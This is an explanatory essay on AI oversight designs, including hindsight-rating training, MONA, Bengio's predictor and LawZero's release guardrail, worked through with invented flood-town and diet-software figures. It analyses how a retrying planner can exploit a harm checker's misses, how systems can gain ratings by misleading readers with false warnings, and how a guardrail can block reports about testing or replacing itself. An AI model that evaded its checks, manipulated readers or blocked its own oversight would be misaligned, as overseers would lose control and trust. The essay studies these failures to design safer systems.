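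The diet software shows what hindsight ratings can and can't correct. Suppose it can describe the pill truthfully, oversell it as a near-certain cure, or recommend the diet with the false warning. Overselling raises the share of patients who take the pill from 90% to 95%. The ratings below are invented and run from 0 to 10. In hindsight, patients who recover give a 9, and those who don't give a 5, or a 3 if the software had oversold the pill to them.

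| Text | Rating on reading | Share who recover | Average rating in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pill, described truthfully | 7 | 0.56 | 7.24 |
| Pill, oversold | 9 | 0.58 | 6.48 |
| Diet, with a false warning | 5 | 0.71 | 7.84 |

Immediate ratings favour overselling the pill. Hindsight ratings rank the truthful description above the oversold one, because disappointed patients rate the software lower. However, they rank the false warning highest, because more of the patients who receive it recover and none of them learn that it was false. The simulation could reveal this to them, but the warning would still rank first unless that lowered its average rating by more than 0.60.

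RLHS therefore trains on delivery value, as people judge it once they know the outcome. The simulation includes how people respond to the advice, so the system can earn a better rating by changing their response. This is better than rewarding advice that merely sounds good, and it may be enough for many products. But Bengio and colleagues' ban on using predicted consequences would rule out RLHS for their predictor.

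The method also depends on the quality of the simulation. *RLHS* notes that a simple query may not capture a long process with many stages. Protecting a town from floods for ten years is such a process, and a simulation that omitted maintenance costs would make an expensive flood wall look like a good recommendation.

### Plans that an overseer wouldn't recognise as good

An overseer who scores plans by her own forecasts may prevent the planner from learning anything she can't appreciate. With MONA, a step that she considers useless gets no approval, even if it would save many lives. A planner trained with ordinary reinforcement learning could learn the value of that step from the results.

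The planner can still propose plans that its human evaluator couldn't have devised, because judging a plan is often easier than inventing one. An engineer might never think of lowering a reservoir two days before a storm, but she can check the suggestion with a model of the river and get help from other software. The difficult cases are plans whose benefits the evaluator can't confirm even with help, such as a treatment that works through an unknown biological mechanism.

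A planner that relies on a predictor trained by Bengio and colleagues' method could in principle recommend such a treatment. The predictor estimates the chance of a cure from causal explanations that fit the records, so nobody has to find the treatment plausible. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio described how to turn the predictor into a system that chooses actions. For each action, the predictor estimates the probability that the action would achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal.

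Bengio also saw a danger in this, because neural networks always make some mistakes and a capable system that searches for high scores can find them. Suppose a planner compares 100,000 plans that each have a 0.60 chance of success, and the predictor mistakenly gives 0.95 to 1 in 10,000 of them. About ten plans then look far better than the rest, and the planner recommends one of them. This can happen without any part of the system trying to mislead anyone, and an overseer who can't judge the plan herself can't notice the error.

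Bengio proposes that the predictor also give a range showing how reliable each estimate is. If the ten plans had a range of 0.30 to 0.99 and the others had 0.55 to 0.65, the planner could rank plans by the lower figure and avoid the ten. This works only if the predictor gives wide ranges when its estimates are wrong, and a search through enough plans may also find wrong estimates with narrow ranges.

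People who follow a plan they can't evaluate have to rely on the predictor's past accuracy. A company would break the ban if it chose between predictors by how their earlier plans turned out, though it could test them on old records held back from training, such as records of floods in other towns. But those records cover plans that people have already tried, which an overseer could often have judged without the predictor.

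## Checking the effects of releasing a plan separately from choosing it

A predictor trained only on fixed records can still forecast what would happen if somebody published a plan. A planner that ranks plans by execution value never uses that forecast, so its ranking doesn't account for the harm some plans do only because people read them.

Suppose the river town asks how to protect its pumping station from sabotage. The best plan lists eleven weak points and the order in which staff should repair them over six weeks. If the staff carry it out, the station will be much safer. But if the council publishes the plan, anyone who wants to flood the town has six weeks to use the list. The execution value leaves out this danger because it is predicted on the assumption that nobody outside the station has seen the report.

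Readers can also misunderstand a plan. "Take one tablet biweekly" is good advice for a drug that patients need every two weeks, but some patients will take it twice a week, which is four times the intended dose. The predictor may predict that a third of patients would do this, but the execution value still describes the outcome for patients who follow the plan as its author meant it.

A human adviser who foresaw the sabotage or the overdoses and handed over the plan anyway would be negligent. Ranking outputs by delivery value would account for these harms, but it would also reward an output for anything it could achieve by misleading readers. A more limited remedy is a release check, which separately tests whether delivering an already chosen output would cause harm. The predicted effects of delivery can then block a plan but can't improve its ranking.

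### The procedure

1. The planner proposes candidate plans.
2. The predictor estimates the results of each plan if people carried it out, using the same wording of the question every time.
3. The planner ranks the plans by a rule that its designers wrote down beforehand, such as fewest expected deaths, with ties going to the shorter plan. It puts the winner into a fixed format.
4. The predictor estimates the probability of harm twice, once supposing that readers receive this output and once supposing that they receive nothing.
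5. An ordinary program compares the two probabilities and releases or withholds the output.

In the tablet example, step 4 would predict the overdoses and step 5 would withhold the text. A pharmacist could then change "biweekly" to "every second Monday".

Withholding a plan is also steering, because the program bases that choice on its effects. But when the program produces one plan and checks it once, it can use readers' predicted reactions only to decide whether to release that plan, not to pick the most persuasive of 100,000 reports.

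*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a similar division for an earlier version of LawZero's design. A second copy of the AI judges whether showing people the first copy's answer would cause harm or break ethical rules. The second copy can't alter the answer, but it might withhold it, for example if the answer is an election forecast that would influence the vote.

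### Changing one term in the ranking

Suppose a programmer changes the score in step 2 from the execution value to the delivery value, replacing do(plan p is carried out) with do(output p is delivered). The planner would then select outputs for their effects on readers. The predictor already predicts the effects of delivery in step 4, so the programmer could make this change without modifying it, simply by calling the wrong function. In the diet software, the change would replace the truthful recommendation with the false warning.

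The release check might not catch the mistake. More patients recover after reading the false warning than after reading nothing, so a check for worse health would let the warning through. The check can stop a steering planner only when the steering increases the particular harm the check tests for.

A less obvious way to make the same mistake is to subtract a penalty for predicted release harm from each plan's execution value. The planner then compares thousands of outputs partly by how readers will react, even though a penalty that grows with the risk looks more refined than a yes-or-no check. Of two reports that recommend the same repairs to the pumping station, the one that doesn't mention how unsafe the station is today may cause less panic and therefore score higher.

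### LawZero's guardrail

LawZero's guardrail is a release check of this kind. The designers first describe a harmful event H in words. The guardrail then calculates how much releasing an answer would raise the log-odds of H, which are ln(p / (1 − p)) for an event of probability p:

rise = log-odds(H | c, do(answer released)) − log-odds(H | c, do(answer withheld))

Here c is the context, which may include the system's earlier releases. The guardrail withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a threshold α. Suppose the probability of harm is 0.010 if the answer is withheld and 0.012 if it is released. The log-odds are about −4.60 and −4.41, a rise of about 0.18, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.1 withholds the answer.

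| Probability of harm if withheld | Probability of harm if released | Rise in log-odds | Decision at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.0105 | 0.05 | Release |
| 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.18 | Withhold |
| 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.08 | Release |
| 0.000001 | 0.000002 | 0.69 | Withhold |

For rare events, a rise in log-odds measures roughly how many times more likely the harm becomes. The guardrail therefore blocks the answer in the last row, which adds a one-in-a-million chance of harm, but releases the one above it, which adds 20,000 times as much. Bengio and colleagues replace very small probabilities with a fixed minimum to avoid infinite log-odds. With a minimum of 0.001, the last row would show no rise, and the guardrail would release that answer too.

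The guardrail reacts to consequences on purpose, which Bengio and colleagues allow because their ban covers only the predictor's training.

Whether the guardrail blocks a plan can depend on how the designers define H. In the earlier flood figures, evacuating cut the expected deaths from 10 to 5, but every evacuation killed at least two people, while four floods out of five killed nobody if the town stayed. Suppose the town will evacuate if it gets the plan and stay if it doesn't. If H is "somebody dies", releasing the plan raises its probability from 0.20 to nearly 1, and the guardrail blocks a plan that would save five lives on average. If H is "more than 20 people die", releasing the plan lowers the probability from 0.20 to about zero, and the guardrail allows it. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of H to people and concede that finding a definition that withstands determined optimisation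 might itself amount to solving the alignment problem.

The design also assumes that withholding a plan is the cautious choice. This is reasonable for a question about next year's flood wall, since the council can wait. It is much less reasonable when the river is already rising, especially if H leaves out the harm from withholding the plan. Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need a separate analysis of the threshold, and that a system that acts needs a conservative default. The 2025 proposal mentions handing over to people or to a simpler AI with narrower limits. The river town could use last year's evacuation plan, which its engineers have already checked.

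A system could also release a plan to fewer people. The list of weak points is dangerous in the council's public papers but probably safe with three engineers at the pumping station. The program could check full publication first and, if the plan fails that check, check delivery to the engineers alone. The designers should choose a small number of audiences and fix their order in advance, because each additional audience gives the system another chance to pass.

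### Trying again until a plan passes

After a veto, the system could check the second-ranked plan, then the third, and so on until one passes. It would then release the plan with the highest execution value among those that pass. Predicted reactions would therefore help determine which plan people see, even though step 2 still doesn't factor in delivery.

This is often what the council wants, since the second plan may be safer to publish. The danger is that the check will miss some harmful plans. Suppose it misses 1% of them. If the system tries 1,000 harmful candidates, about 10 will pass, and only one has to pass for the system to recommend a harmful plan. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 3% after three such candidates, 10% after ten and 63% after a hundred.

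A plan that passes after many failures also deserves less trust than one that passes at once. Suppose the check passes 95% of harmless plans and 1% of harmful ones. For a routine request, perhaps 5% of the candidates are harmful, so only about 1 in 1,800 of the plans that pass would do harm. But if 99% of the candidates are harmful, about half of the plans that pass would do harm. A long run of rejections suggests that most of the candidates for that request are harmful.

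These sums assume that the misses are random, and a planner that has learned where the check is weak would get past it much more often. Fornasiere and colleagues let an untrusted generator propose ideas freely, as long as a neutral estimator has to approve them. They compare this to the separation of powers, in which a court independently evaluates the charges that the police bring. This works only if the estimator can withstand whatever the generator produces. If developers train the generator on which of its plans passed, it can learn to exploit the estimator's mistakes even if nobody intends it to. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) lists as an open problem how to ensure that the system proposing actions hasn't found loopholes in the risk estimator.

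They also suggest a way to miss fewer harmful actions, which is to check the highest risk estimate from any sufficiently plausible theory of the world instead of the average. Suppose there are ten equally plausible theories, one of which is correct. If the risk of an action is 0.001 under nine of them and 0.20 under the tenth, the average is about 0.02, and a check with a limit of 0.05 would approve the action. The more cautious check would use 0.20 and reject it.

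In one experiment, a simulated agent had up to 25 turns to choose among ten actions that gave different rewards, and a reward above a certain level caused a fatal explosion. Before every choice, a guardrail ruled out actions whose estimated risk was too high. If it ruled out all ten, the episode ended. The most cautious versions prevented nearly all deaths, but they rejected almost every action, so the agent collected little reward. Less cautious versions usually underestimated the danger of actions whose true risk was 0.5. A planner that retries will eventually find a plan whose danger the check underestimates, but a check cautious enough to prevent this may leave the council without a plan.

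### Limiting the retries

The simplest protection is to cap the number of tries per request. If the check misses 1% of harmful plans, a request that produces only harmful plans will get one approved within three tries about 3% of the time. The cap rarely blocks harmless requests. If the check wrongly rejects 5% of harmless plans and its errors are independent, it rejects all three plans for about one harmless request in 8,000. The cap has to cover reworded versions of the same request, or users will exceed it by asking again.

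Another protection is to screen the request before planning starts. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that another copy of their system could filter out questions whose answers are likely to cause significant harm. This filter would reject a request for ways to disable the town's pumps.

The system could also show several plans. The planner would choose its top five by execution value before any check, and the program would then delete those that failed and show the rest with their scores. The council makes the final choice, and no lower-ranked plan replaces a deleted one. But the check could still miss something in any of the five, and if only one plan survives, the list is in effect a recommendation. The program could print "four of five plans withheld" so that the council at least knows what happened. It could also check the whole list as a single output, which needs only one decision,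 but then one harmful plan would block four good ones.

A log of rejected plans would show an auditor how many candidates were rejected before one was released. It would also contain the texts that the check rejected as dangerous to publish, so few people should have access to it. Developers would also have to keep it out of the generator's training data, because a generator trained to avoid rejections may learn to produce harmful plans that the check misses instead of safer plans.

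Harm can still accumulate over many releases that each pass on the first try. In the explosion experiment, the agent often died when the guardrail limited the risk of each action to 0.1, even when the guardrail used the true probabilities. An agent that takes a 10% risk 25 times has about a 93% chance of dying.

LawZero's guardrail has the same weakness. If 50 releases each raise the log-odds of harm by just under 0.1 and these increases add up, the probability of harm rises from 0.010 to about 0.60. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit for the whole period of use and suggest dividing it among the releases as a risk budget. A total budget of 0.5 in log-odds would allow an average increase of 0.01 for each of 50 releases and keep the probability below about 0.017. Before relying on such a budget, developers would have to establish how the effects of separate releases combine,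 because two harmless reports might together reveal something that neither reveals alone.

### When the plan concerns the checker

Suppose the planning system recommends taking the guardrail out of service for two weeks to test it. If the council receives the report, it will probably agree, and other reports will go out unchecked during the test. The guardrail forecasts a 0.010 probability of harm in those two weeks if the report is withheld and 0.012 if it is released, so the guardrail withholds the report.

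The guardrail can do this without any wish to survive, and its forecast may well be right. But the forecast depends on how much harm the guardrail prevents, which is what the test would measure. Suppose the forecast assumes that the guardrail stops 99% of the harm from other reports, but because of a fault it stops only 20%. The true probability of harm is then already about 0.0116 with the guardrail running, and releasing the report would raise it only to 0.012. The rise in log-odds is about 0.03, well under the threshold, so the council should have received the report, and blocking it prevented the test that would have revealed the fault.

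The 2025 proposal suggests that another copy of the system could guard the first when the stakes are high. But a copy with the same training may well share the first one's mistakes, as the insurer's related reviewer might. It would probably also overestimate how much harm the guardrail prevents. A separately trained checker would be better, though it also relies on forecasts. If one predictor supplies both the execution values in step 2 and the harm estimates in step 4, a fault in it can make a bad plan look both good and safe to release.

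A judge can't decide a case about her own removal, and the town could apply the same rule to its guardrail. Reports about testing, replacing or switching off the guardrail would go straight to named people, regardless of what the guardrail predicted. Because no machine would have checked these reports, they should contain only steps and numbers in the fixed format.

Somebody still has to decide which reports concern the guardrail. A plan to move the town's computers to another building might switch the guardrail off without mentioning it. If the guardrail sorted the reports itself, it would regain its veto. The staff could instead keep a list of the machines, suppliers and contracts the guardrail depends on, and use an ordinary program to search each plan for them. The list will be incomplete, so people should also read a random sample of the reports that the guardrail withholds.
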